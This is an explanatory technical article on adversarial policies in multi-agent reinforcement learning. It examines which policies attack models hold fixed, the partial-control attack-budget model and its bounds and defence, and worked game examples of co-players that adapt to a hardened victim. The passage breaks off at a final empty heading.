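# Fixed-policy assumptions in adversarial reinforcement learning when the co-player can adapt to the victim

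## What is held fixed when an attacker exploits a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high total reward. Many agents share their environment with others, as a self-driving car shares the road with other drivers and a trading program shares an exchange with other traders. An attacker who cannot touch the agent's software or sensors may still control another participant and use it to make the agent fail. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes what such an attacker can and cannot do. For example, a hostile driver can drive into another car's view but cannot rewrite the pixels in its camera image, and a hostile trader can send orders that appear in the victim's market data but cannot edit a third party's orders.

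The *victim* is the trained agent whose performance the attacker wants to reduce. A *co-player* is another agent in the victim's environment, either a competitor or a teammate. The *attacker* is whoever controls a co-player, fully or partly, to harm the victim, and the *adversarial policy* is the behaviour that the attacker trains or chooses for that co-player. Most analyses of these attacks assume that one party stays fixed while another learns. Which party is fixed varies from paper to paper, and the results depend on it.

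### Two robots in a ring

*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RoboSumo, a 3D physics simulation in which two many-legged robots wrestle in a ring. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. The winner gains 2,000 points, the loser loses 2,000, and each robot loses 1,000 in a draw.

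The *state* is the situation in the ring at one instant. Each robot observes both robots' positions, its own joint angles and velocities, and the forces on its own body. Its *actions* are continuous values that drive its joints. A bout, or *episode*, lasts 500 time steps. A *policy* is the rule that chooses the robot's actions from its observations, usually with some randomness. The policy is *stationary* if it picks actions from the current state alone and does not change over time.

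In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), one robot wrestler trained in this kind of match learned to charge, while its opponent learned to step out of the way at the edge of the ring. In this example, the charging robot will be the victim and its opponent the co-player.

The mathematical model of such a match is a *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a starting distribution over states, and a transition function. The transition function P(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the victim takes action a and the co-player takes action b in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. RoboSumo uses 0.995, so a win at step 500 counts for about 8 per cent as much as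 an immediate one. With only one agent, the model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning.

The victim follows policy π and the co-player follows policy σ. The victim's *value* V(π, σ) is its expected discounted total reward under these policies. The attacker wants to minimize this value. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that the contest between attacker and victim is therefore zero-sum, even if the two agents were previously teammates.

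### Best response, exploitability and the worst case

A *best response* is the policy that does best for its owner against a given policy of the other agent. For an attacker facing π, it is the σ that makes V(π, σ) smallest. *Exploitability* measures how badly a policy does against that opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure it from the value of the game, v, which is what an optimal policy can secure in a two-player zero-sum game:

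exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of V(π, σ)

Rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, is a simple example. The value of the game is zero. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is always to play paper, which beats rock half the time, loses to scissors a quarter of the time and otherwise ties. The victim then averages −1/4 per round, so its exploitability is 1/4. A victim that plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

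Liu and colleagues drop the reference point v and define exploitability as the negative of the victim's worst-case value. In a fixed zero-sum game with a fully controlled co-player, the two definitions differ only by a constant, so victims rank in the same order under both.

Neither number captures everything that people mean by a weak agent. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They therefore train an attacker and measure how much training it needs. This is also more practical than computing an exact best response, which requires a pass through the whole game tree. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker may exist.

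A *worst-case guarantee* is the lowest value a policy can receive against any opponent the threat model allows. The threat model lists what the attacker can do, and adding to that list can only lower the guarantee or leave it unchanged. A guarantee computed over stationary co-players covers learning co-players only if someone also shows that learning gives them no extra power.

### Why freezing the other agent helps

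In the earlier example at the edge of the ring, suppose the victim charges with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2. If it charges and the co-player steps aside, the victim falls out nine times in ten. If it waits, stepping aside achieves nothing. The co-player's chance of winning by stepping aside is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Because the victim's probabilities are fixed, the co-player can treat the victim as part of the ring, like a slippery patch of floor, and doesn't have to outguess it.

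The general calculation does the same thing in every state. Take the game's transition function, weight each possible victim action by the probability that the frozen policy π gives it, and add up:

P_π(s′ | s, b) = sum over a of π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

The transition probabilities now depend only on the state and the co-player's own action, and averaging the rewards in the same way completes a single-agent MDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states as a proposition that if all other agents follow fixed stationary policies, the remaining agent faces an MDP whose optimal policy is exactly a best response to them.

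Freezing the victim makes the attack much easier in practice, because the attacker needs no game theory and can run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by freezing a checkpoint of it and training a best-response agent against the frozen copy. A compact network is enough for the best-response agent. In the three-player version, one agent learns while two frozen copies of Solly fill the other seats. Against a Solly checkpoint trained for only 10,000 steps, the best-response agents won about one point per round.

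Fixing the victim's policy also simplifies the attacker's problem when teams compete. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies two competing groups of agents and proves that once the victim group's joint policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the whole group as part of the environment. The attacker's own agents still have to coordinate with one another, so the attacker is left with a multi-agent problem involving only its own side.

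A neural network with fixed weights can still have a memory, so that its next action depends on what happened earlier in the bout. Garrido-Merchán's proposition covers this case too, but the state must then include the other agent's memory. If the attacker cannot see that memory, the problem becomes a *partially observable* MDP, in which part of the state is hidden. This applies to some of the best-known experiments, those of Gleave and colleagues. Their reduction uses a victim that acts on the current state, but the victims in their sumo games were recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. The attacker can still train against such a victim, but the single-agent MDP only approximates the problem it faces.

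If the victim's weights change between episodes, the model fits even less well, because the transition probabilities and rewards drift. The usual proof that a learning algorithm converges then no longer applies. In the ring, a victim that learns to charge only 10 per cent of the time cuts the value of stepping aside from 0.72 to 0.09, so a co-player relying on its old experience would overvalue that move.

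### Four policies that papers freeze

**The victim's policy** is what papers most openly hold fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend this by pointing to safety-critical engineering, where engineers usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Ma and colleagues add that a manufacturer selling drones or legged robots does not want them exploring new behaviour in a customer's hands, and that even with periodic upgrades the parameters may stay the same for months or years. An attacker who finds one weakness can then use it against every customer. These are good reasons, at least for physical machines. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still assumes a fixed victim policy. The attack framework it calls adaptive changes the attacker's reward function.

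**The original policy of a partly hijacked co-player** is the one it followed before the attack and still follows whenever the attacker is not in control. Liu and colleagues model partial control with an *attack budget*, the probability at each time step that the attacker chooses the co-player's action. They define the victim's exploitability for a given budget and original policy, so if the original policy changes, the earlier figure no longer applies to the opponent the victim faces. The engineering reasons for freezing the victim do not establish whether this policy stays fixed, since the co-player may belong to somebody else.

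**The policies of the remaining agents** matter when there are more than two agents. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, put one saboteur into a cooperative team and hold the joint policy of all the other teammates fixed during deployment. Those teammates act on their histories of observations, so they can react to the saboteur during an episode, but they cannot learn from it. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also hold the policies of bystanders fixed. One of their driving simulations has three victim cars, three attacking cars and two other vehicles, and only the attacking cars adapt their policies. Real bystanders might brake earlier after a few near misses or get in the way more often, and either response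 would change how much damage the attack does.

Cooperative systems also assume that every teammate carries out its assigned action. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) lists ways this assumption can fail at deployment: malfunction, silent compromise or deliberate deviation. Its model holds the membership of the compromised group fixed, but the defender does not know which agents are in it.

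**The adversarial policy once trained** is the easiest fixed element to overlook, because it changed during training. Li and colleagues train their saboteur in simulation, freeze its parameters and then put it on real robots. The victim's owner can then apply the reduction described above with the roles reversed, treating the frozen policy as part of the environment and training a best response to it. Beating this one attacker is little evidence that the victim would beat an attacker who trains again.

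| Policy held fixed | Who may still move | What is lost if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's | The attacker | The attacker's single-agent problem; a learned attack may stop working |
| The original policy of a partly hijacked co-player | The attacker, on the steps it controls, and the victim during defensive training | The meaning of the victim's exploitability figure, which assumed that original policy |
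| Those of other teammates and bystanders | The attacker's agents | The damage estimate, since the others may compensate for the attack or make it worse |
| The adversarial policy after training | The victim, if its owner retrains it | Any assurance that rests on beating that one policy |

Researchers can change these assumptions one at a time. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) has one procedure for finding adversarial policies and another for *adversarial training*. The attacker minimises the victim's return in both. The only difference is that the victim is fixed in the first and learns against the attacker in the second.

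### Three speeds of adaptation

An *adaptive co-player* changes its behaviour in response to what the victim does. It can adapt at very different speeds, and each speed affects the single-agent reduction differently.

The fastest adaptation happens within an episode. After seeing the victim charge twice, the wrestler steps aside the third time. It can do this using memory, without changing its weights, which researchers also call in-context learning. Al-Shedivat and colleagues include agents of this type, among them one whose memory persists from bout to bout as long as it faces the same opponent. For anyone modelling such a co-player from outside, its memory is a hidden part of the state.

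**Between episodes**, a co-player can update its weights and a human can practise, which makes the environment non-stationary for the victim. RoboSumo matches have many rounds, and both wrestlers may change their policies after each one. One method continues ordinary training during the match. Another uses an update rule, learned in advance, that improves the policy from a handful of bouts. In several of these tests, however, the opponent stepped through stored versions of itself on a preset schedule, so it grew stronger without adapting to anything the other robot did.

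Adaptation **between releases** is slower. A company collects failures, retrains its agent and ships a new version. The co-player's weights do not change until the next release, so a model that treats them as fixed can be accurate for that whole period. Each new release requires a new analysis.

The validate-then-freeze argument applies to the victim, whose operator has reasons to keep it unchanged. A co-player may be a human driver, or a rival's trading program or another manufacturer's robot, whose owner may prefer that it keep learning. The argument therefore leaves open whether, during an attack on the victim, the co-player can react within an episode, learn between episodes, or be replaced by a retrained version.

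## The partial-control model, in which the hijacked agent otherwise keeps its original policy

Liu and colleagues assume that a partly hijacked co-player follows its original policy whenever the attacker is not in control. They published this model in 2023 and presented it at ICLR in 2024. They use the assumption in their bounds on the damage, their defence and the proof that the defence converges.

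The partial-control model addresses two objections to earlier work, in which the attacker chose every action of the co-player. A real attacker may have only partial control, and a fully controlled co-player may behave oddly enough to attract notice.

### A random draw at every step

Imagine a co-player that its owner has trained and put into service with an original policy σ₀. An attacker then breaks into its controls. At each time step the attacker picks the action with probability ε, the attack budget, and otherwise σ₀ picks it as before. If the adversarial policy is σ_A, the victim faces a mixture:

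σ_ε(b | s) = (1 − ε) × σ₀(b | s) + ε × σ_A(b | s)

The attacker has no control when ε = 0 and full control, the case Gleave and colleagues studied, when ε = 1. Suppose a wrestler at the edge of the ring originally steps aside 10 per cent of the time, and the attacker would always make it step aside. With ε = 0.2, the wrestler steps aside with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

In a 500-step bout, this attacker controls the agent's action on about 100 steps, but it cannot choose which ones. If a single step decides the bout, the attacker has a 0.2 chance of controlling that step, no matter how little it interfered earlier.

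The budget ε means something different under each of the two objections. If the attacker has limited access, ε measures how much control the break-in gave it, and the owner's software chooses the remaining actions. If the attacker has full access but wants to avoid notice, it chooses ε itself and imitates σ₀ the rest of the time. A self-imposed limit is weak protection, because the attacker can raise ε whenever the gain is worth the risk of discovery. A guarantee computed for ε = 0.2 is therefore more convincing when access is limited, though in that case the co-player's owner decides whether σ₀ stays the same.

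With this mixture, exploitability as Liu and colleagues define it becomes:

exploitability(π) = − min over σ_A of V(π, (1 − ε)σ₀ + εσ_A)

The definition measures only how badly the victim can do, not how well the attacker's policy would hold up against a different victim. A *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither side gains by deviating, accounts for both. The paper proves that the victim's policy in such a pair has the lowest possible exploitability, but a defender can aim for that policy alone.

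The earlier rock-paper-scissors player, who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, shows how much exploitability depends on σ₀. This victim averages +1/4 per round against scissors, zero against rock and −1/4 against paper, so the attacker always plays paper. With the budget ε fixed at 0.2, the victim averages 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15 if the hijacked co-player originally played only scissors, which gives an exploitability of −0.15. The same victim's exploitability is 0.05 if the co-player originally played only rock, and 0.25 if it originally played only paper.

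### How much damage a budget allows

It seems natural that a small budget should do little harm. Liu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the attack changes the victim's value by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof adds up small changes. At any state, replacing σ₀ with the mixture changes the co-player's action probabilities by at most 2ε in total. The probabilities of the next state therefore also change by at most 2ε. These changes accumulate as the episode goes on, because a wrestler who is in the wrong place now will probably be in the wrong place later. If d is the discounted share of time that play spends in each state, the attack shifts d by at most

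2εγ / (1 − γ)

summed over all states. The victim loses reward both because it visits worse states and because the co-player acts differently in the states it does visit. Adding the two effects gives 2ε/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the total discounted weight of the episode, 1/(1 − γ), gives the bound on value.

With γ = 0.99, the bound on value is 2ε/0.0001, or 20,000ε. No policy can have a value above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 0.005, which is one hijacked action in 200. At ε = 0.2, it allows a loss of 4,000. The bound on visited states has a largest meaningful value of 2, which it passes once ε exceeds about 0.0101. At RoboSumo's discount factor of 0.995, the bound on value becomes uninformative once ε exceeds 0.0025. These bounds are therefore rarely useful to a defender in long tasks.

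A sharper proof would not help much, because rare hostile actions can do damage on that scale. When mistakes are permanent, a low budget is no evidence that the damage will be low. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, cannot get up after a fall, and is knocked over by every hijacked action. Its value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, it loses 0.98 of its 100 points, about half of what the bound allows. With ε = 0.005 it loses 33 points, and with ε = 0.2 it loses 95.

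The case for stealth therefore rests on experiments. Liu and colleagues trained attackers in three RoboSumo match-ups (spider, ant and bug robots, each against its own kind) and compared the states that the victim sees with and without an attack. Attackers with ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.7 shifted the distribution of states much less than a fully controlled co-player did, on three measures of distance. The researchers also visually compared an attacker with ε = 0.2 and an unconstrained one with the same winning rate, and the constrained attacker again caused the smaller shift. Matching the winning rates makes this comparison fair, but an unconstrained attacker may be able to win more often, and the paper reports a trade-off between winning and stealth.

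These distances compare averages over many states. A monitor could instead look for signs such as jerky changes of action, which a fresh random draw at every step might well produce. The experiments do not test the attackers against such a monitor.

### Averaging the original policy into the game

The mixture contains three policies: the victim's, the attacker's and the original one. Standard theory for zero-sum Markov games has room for only two players. The key step in the proof of Liu and colleagues removes the original policy by building it into the rules of a new game. For victim action a and attacker action b, the new game has these transitions and rewards:

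P_mix(s′ | s, a, b) = (1 − ε) × [sum over b′ of σ₀(b′ | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b′)] + ε × P(s′ | s, a, b)

r_mix(s, a, b) = (1 − ε) × [sum over b′ of σ₀(b′ | s) × r(s, a, b′)] + ε × r(s, a, b)

In this game the attacker chooses an action at every step, but the co-player takes it only with probability ε and otherwise follows its original policy, σ₀. Suppose again that the victim charges at the edge of the ring. It falls out with probability 0.9 if the co-player steps aside and, say, 0.2 if the co-player stands firm. The original policy steps aside 10 per cent of the time, so against σ₀ alone the victim falls with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. With ε = 0.2, the attacker can raise this to at most 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.396 by always choosing to step aside, or lower it to no less than 0.256 by always choosing to stand firm.

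Every pair of victim and adversarial policies earns the same value and visits each state with the same frequency in the new game as in the original attack, so known results about two-player Markov games carry over. The most important is *gradient domination*. A policy's value is a complicated function of its probabilities, and hill-climbing can get stuck on a minor peak. Gradient domination rules this out for one player facing a fixed opponent, because the gap between its policy's value and the best achievable value is at most a constant times how much it could still gain by moving uphill. A policy that no small change can improve is therefore a best response.

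The original policy's probabilities σ₀(b′ | s) appear in both sums, which define a single game only if those probabilities are fixed. They may depend on the current state, but not on the round of training or the victim's policy π. If the co-player's owner retrained it in response to the victim, each change to π would also change P_mix and r_mix, and the proof would no longer be about one fixed game.

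### The older model behind the mixture

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) uses the same formula for a different failure, in which an adversary replaces the agent's intended action with probability α. The paper compares this to someone suddenly pushing a robot. The resulting policy is (1 − α)π + απ̄, where π is the agent's own policy and π̄ is the adversary's.

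In this model the share 1 − α belongs to the policy under training, so no third policy has to stay fixed, as one would if the mixture described a co-player's actions. Restricted Nash response, an older method from computer poker, also mixes a fixed opponent model with a free opponent.

Because the agent and its adversary never act at the same step, the agent's best action at a state does not depend on what the adversary would do there. Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent can therefore play optimally with a deterministic policy. They also prove that their training procedure converges to the optimum, with each round removing at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. That fraction is 1 per cent when γ = 0.99 and the step size is at its largest.

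When the attacker controls another agent, the victim and the attacker act simultaneously, and a deterministic victim may be easy to beat. In rock-paper-scissors with ε = 1, a victim that always plays the same move loses every round, so training has to find the right mixture of moves, which is harder.

### A fast attacker and a slow victim

The defence of Liu and colleagues is a form of adversarial training. In its exact version, each round has two steps:

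1. The attacker computes a complete best response to the victim's current policy, under the budget ε and with σ₀ fixed.
2. The victim makes one small improvement against that attacker, as if the attacker's policy were fixed.

Finding a full best response in every round takes a lot of computation, so in the practical version both sides make small updates at the same time, with a much larger learning rate for the attacker. If the difference in rates is large enough, the attacker has nearly finished adapting each time the victim updates. The paper calls this *timescale separation*.

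Rock-paper-scissors shows why the two sides' learning speeds matter. If the victim plays mostly rock, the attacker moves to paper, the victim to scissors, and the attacker to rock. When both sides learn at the same speed, they can repeat this cycle indefinitely. Liu and colleagues compare five training methods on this game. In four, both sides use the same kind of update, either small gradient steps or full best responses, and update either simultaneously or in turn. None of the four brings the victim to low exploitability. The fifth pairs small steps by the victim with full best responses by the attacker, and it brings the victim's exploitability close to zero.

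A slow victim always faces an attacker that has already found its current weakness, so each step improves the victim's worst case. Reversing the speeds would not work here, because once a slow attacker had settled on playing each move a third of the time, "always rock" would be a best response for the victim, even though it is as exploitable as a policy can be. In the model of Tessler and colleagues, by contrast, either the victim or the attacker can compute the full response.

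### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers any budget from 0 to 1 and any desired accuracy δ. After enough rounds T, the training satisfies

average over rounds of exploitability(π_t) ≤ min over π of exploitability(π) + δ

For the exact version, T grows like 1/δ², multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/(1 − γ) and a coefficient explained in the next paragraphs. For the practical version, T is also polynomial, but the victim's learning rate has to shrink like δ⁸ and the attacker's like δ⁴. Together with the supporting lemma, this makes T grow like 1/δ¹⁰. Ignoring constants, δ = 0.1 requires 10 billion rounds, compared with 100 for the exact version, though each of those 100 includes a full best response. The result therefore shows that the method works in principle, but doesn't provide a practical training schedule.

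The guarantee is that a policy drawn at random from the whole training run is, in expectation, within δ of the most robust one, but the last policy might not be. Liu and colleagues write that known techniques would extend the proof to the last policy and to gradients estimated from samples.

"Most robust" is also relative. If every policy does badly against some attacker, so does the most robust one, and the theorem guarantees only that the victim does about as well as possible.

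The proof treats a policy as a table with one probability for each action in each state, so it does not cover neural networks. It also requires a bounded *mismatch coefficient*, which compares how often play visits each state with how often episodes start there. If episodes start only at the centre of the ring but important play happens at the edge, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no finite training time. The starting distribution must give some probability to the states that come up when one side plays any policy and the other plays a suitably chosen best response, but it can leave out other reachable states.

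Finally, the theorem applies only when σ₀ and ε are the same in training as in the attack, so it doesn't cover an attacker who takes over a co-player with a different original policy.

### Tests in Kuhn poker and RoboSumo

Kuhn poker is a two-player card game small enough for a program to search its whole game tree. This lets Liu and colleagues run the exact version of the defence and measure exploitability without relying on a trained attacker, which might be weak. They trained small neural networks with two gradient methods and averaged the results over five runs. The exact version converged fastest, reached the lowest exploitability and varied least between runs. The practical version performed almost as well when the attacker's learning rate was sufficiently larger than the victim's, and it outperformed training with equal learning rates. These results support the explanation behind the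 method, although the theorem does not cover these networks.

RoboSumo is far too large for a tree search, so the researchers trained each victim for 30 million time steps, froze it, and trained a new attacker against it for 20 million. This again gives only a lower bound on exploitability. They compared two-speed training with adversarial training at equal speeds, *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, and *fictitious play*, in which it trains against a mixture of past opponents. At budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, the attacker scored lowest against the victim from two-speed training. That victim's score also settled quickly during training. Equal speeds led to large swings, but the plot showing them covers a single run.

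A defender rarely knows the attacker's budget exactly, so Liu and colleagues also tested victims trained for the wrong budget. The table gives the attacker's score, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

| Victim trained for | Attack with ε = 0.3 | Attack with ε = 0.7 | Attack with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| ε = 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| ε = 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
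| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Every defended victim does better than the undefended one, and training for the correct budget gives the best result in each column. The researchers describe the effect of a wrong budget as small, which is fair when the defender overestimates the attacker. At ε = 0.3, the attacker scores 0.44 against a victim trained for full control, compared with 0.38 against one trained for ε = 0.3. Underestimating the attacker does much more harm. With full control, the attacker scores 0.71 against a victim trained for ε = 0.3, compared with 0.50 against one trained for full control.

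Based on these numbers, a defender who is unsure of the attack budget should train for full control. The defender then also doesn't need to know the original policy, because it disappears from the mixture at ε = 1. Training for full control might make the victim do worse when nobody attacks, but the table has no column for ε = 0 that would show this. The table also varies only the budget, so it provides no evidence about a victim that trained with the wrong original policy.

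### Later models that keep or relax the mixture

Some later researchers kept the random draw. A different team, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), developed an algorithm for the single-agent setting of Tessler and colleagues in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*. The algorithm learns a robust policy from the least data that theory allows, up to minor factors.

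The mixture also appears in much larger systems. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies which members of a large cooperative group an attacker should hijack to do the most harm. Each hijacked agent has its own budget and otherwise follows the group's fixed policy. The attacker chooses the targets and their budgets at the start of each episode and cannot change them until the next. Choosing 100 agents out of 1,000 leaves far too many combinations to try them all, so the method estimates the damage from records of normal operation and adds targets one at a time. It found more damaging sets than the alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks.

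The partial-control model keeps the policy fixed because it simulates an attack on a deployed system, which does not adapt in response. The agents still react to the average behaviour of the group, including the hijacked members, but their rule for reacting does not change. The victims follow the same fixed policy as the hijacked agents do when the attacker is not controlling them. Assuming that both are fixed is more plausible when a single operator freezes the whole group than when the co-player has a different owner.

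*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assigns control once per episode instead of drawing it at every step. An agent is either cooperative or hostile for the whole episode, and its teammates do not know which. In an episode with an attack, the hijacked agent never uses its original policy, so the estimated damage in that episode does not depend on that policy.

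Making one assignment per episode also makes memory useful, because a hostile action at step 10 is then strong evidence that more will follow. Under the mixture, a victim that already knew σ₀ and σ_A would learn nothing from that action about who will be in control at step 11. The agents in this model keep a running estimate of who is hostile and act on it, so their behaviour changes as evidence builds up, even though their policies stay fixed during the attack.

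Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, go further by adding a learning program, the Switcher, that observes a cooperative team during training and decides which agent should fail and when. An adversary then chooses the failing agent's actions. The Switcher either incurs a penalty for each intervention or may intervene only a limited number of times. In a road traffic simulation, it concentrated its interventions on junctions and on the points where cars enter or leave.

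When the attacker takes control can matter more than how many steps it controls. In a 500-step bout, an attacker that takes control at random with probability ε = 0.01 per step gets five actions on average and has a 1 per cent chance of controlling any particular decisive step. An attacker that can choose its five steps can make sure the decisive one is among them. A defence tuned to random control of 1 per cent of steps could be badly unprepared for this second attacker.

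The Switcher's teammates learn alongside it, so the policy that a failing agent would otherwise follow changes throughout training. Mguni and colleagues prove that the game has a unique worst-case value and that a simplified version of their method converges to an equilibrium, though the proof does not extend to the deep networks in their experiments. Their best improvements in final performance were 21.4 per cent in a pursuit game and 116.7 per cent in battles based on StarCraft. All this learning happens while a single cooperative team is being trained. The model does not include a co-player whose separate owner keeps retraining it after the victim is deployed.

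## What changes if the original policy adapts to the victim

Suppose the hijacked co-player's owner keeps retraining it, or it learns by itself. A defender who hardens the victim then also changes which behavior earns the co-player reward, so the original policy σ₀ becomes a function of the victim's policy π. This can hurt or help the victim, depending on the co-player's incentives.

### The case for a fixed original policy

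A co-player's owner may freeze its weights for the same reason that a victim's owner does, but the co-player's behaviour can still change. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. Defecting earns a higher reward in any single round, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The training opponents were simple random strategies, each with five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which opponent it faced, so it learned to work this out during play and move to a best response within the episode.

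The researchers then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's tendency to adapt and got it to cooperate on unequal terms.

A co-player that adapts to the victim doesn't fit the partial-control model, in which σ₀ depends only on the current state. If the co-player has memory, it can react to its own hijacked actions and to the victim's responses. An attacker who controls 20 per cent of the steps can then influence the other 80 per cent as well.

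Another argument for a fixed σ₀ is that attacks may be short. If the owner retrains the co-player once a month and an attack lasts an afternoon, the co-player's weights probably won't change during the attack. But adaptation through memory is faster. *CooT* (2025) tests an agent in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, by suddenly replacing its partner with one that has different preferences. The agent needed 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to reach the score expected with the new partner.

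The length of the attack also understates how long the co-player has to adapt. The defender trains the victim against a σ₀ observed beforehand, and the co-player may then interact with the hardened victim for months before anyone attacks.

A fixed σ₀ also makes the problem well defined, since Liu and colleagues measure exploitability for a given original policy. A defender could instead specify a response rule, which gives the σ₀ that each victim policy would bring about. The problem would stay well defined, but the defender would have to know the rule. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) sets up a general problem of this kind, in which the environment's rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy the learner deploys.

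### A competitor that learns to beat the hardened victim

Consider an invented game of rock-paper-scissors, scored as before, with an attack budget of ε = 0.2. The co-player's original policy is always rock. The victim's most robust choice is always paper. It wins the 80 per cent of rounds that σ₀ controls and, at worst, loses the 20 per cent that the attacker controls:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

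No mixture of moves has a better worst case at this budget. Adding some rock would protect the victim against the attacker's scissors, but the victim would lose more against σ₀ than it gained. The gain exceeds the loss only when ε is greater than 1/3.

If the co-player is a competitor that learns, it sees that the victim always plays paper and switches to scissors. The victim then loses every round, whether or not the attacker is in control, and its value falls from 0.6 to −1. Playing each move a third of the time would have guaranteed a value of 0 against any original policy and any attacker.

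Even a co-player that adapts only partially can cause trouble. If it moves a share q of its play from rock to scissors, the victim's worst-case value is 0.6 − 1.6q, so paper is worse than random play once the co-player uses scissors more than 37.5 per cent of the time.

The defender could observe the new σ₀ and retrain, but the two sides may then cycle endlessly, as a victim and an attacker do when they learn at equal speeds. In that cycle, each new version of the victim has a calculated guarantee of 0.6 but gets −1 once the co-player adapts to it.

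### A teammate that follows the victim to a safer choice

In a second invented game, the victim and the co-player are teammates who both receive the same payoff:

| | Co-player plays A | Co-player plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 0.9 |

The original policy σ₀ always plays A, and ε is again 0.2. If σ₀ stays fixed, the victim should play A, which earns 1 when σ₀ acts and −1 when the attacker acts, for an average of 0.6. If the victim played B, it would earn 0 against σ₀, and the attacker would also choose A to keep the payoff at 0.

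A teammate that adapts helpfully would respond to B by playing B. The victim would earn 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, even if the attacker chose A whenever it had control. Coordinating on B yields a slightly lower reward than coordinating on A in normal operation, but a hijacked action does less damage. With this teammate, B becomes the better choice once ε exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

| Game and victim's choice | Worst-case value if σ₀ stays fixed | Worst-case value if σ₀ adapts |
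|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, always paper | 0.6 | −1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, equal mixture | 0 | 0 |
| Shared payoff, always A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shared payoff, always B | 0 | 0.72 |

The static assumption therefore makes paper look better than it is and B look worse. A defender cannot correct for this with a safety margin in one direction, because the sign of the error depends on the co-player's incentives.

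Moving to B is still risky, because the victim gets no reward until its teammate follows. Compared with staying at A, the victim loses 0.6 in each round it waits and gains only 0.12 in each round they coordinate on B. In a 20-round game, moving increases the victim's total reward only if the teammate follows within three rounds.

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) measured a similar trade-off without an attacker. They trained agents with some partners that followed one fixed convention and others that could adapt to several. The tasks included a 20-round matching game, a task in which two agents must meet at one of six landmarks, and a simulated manufacturing job. Where some conventions gave higher rewards than others, the agents learned to test whether a partner would move to a better one. Compared with existing methods, this raised their scores by 10–50 per cent with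 adaptive partners and lowered them by 0–5 per cent with fixed partners.

In the matching game, the trained agent spent three to six rounds testing a partner fixed on the worst convention before giving in, while most of the other methods gave in after one to three. The results suggest that treating every partner as fixed can lose more reward than a few rounds of testing would, at least when the partner shares the agent's goal. An attacker could make the test harder to interpret, since a hijacked action can look like a refusal to adapt.

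Ordinary retraining would not discover B in the invented game, because each player's best response to the other playing A is to play A. Mandal and colleagues call a policy *performatively stable* if it is optimal when the environment it brings about is held fixed, and they prove that repeated retraining converges to such a policy under certain conditions. A *performatively optimal* policy is the best one after accounting for how the environment reacts to each policy, which is also the idea behind *policy regret*. Always playing A is performatively stable in this game, but playing B is performatively optimal.

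### A co-player that learns from the attack

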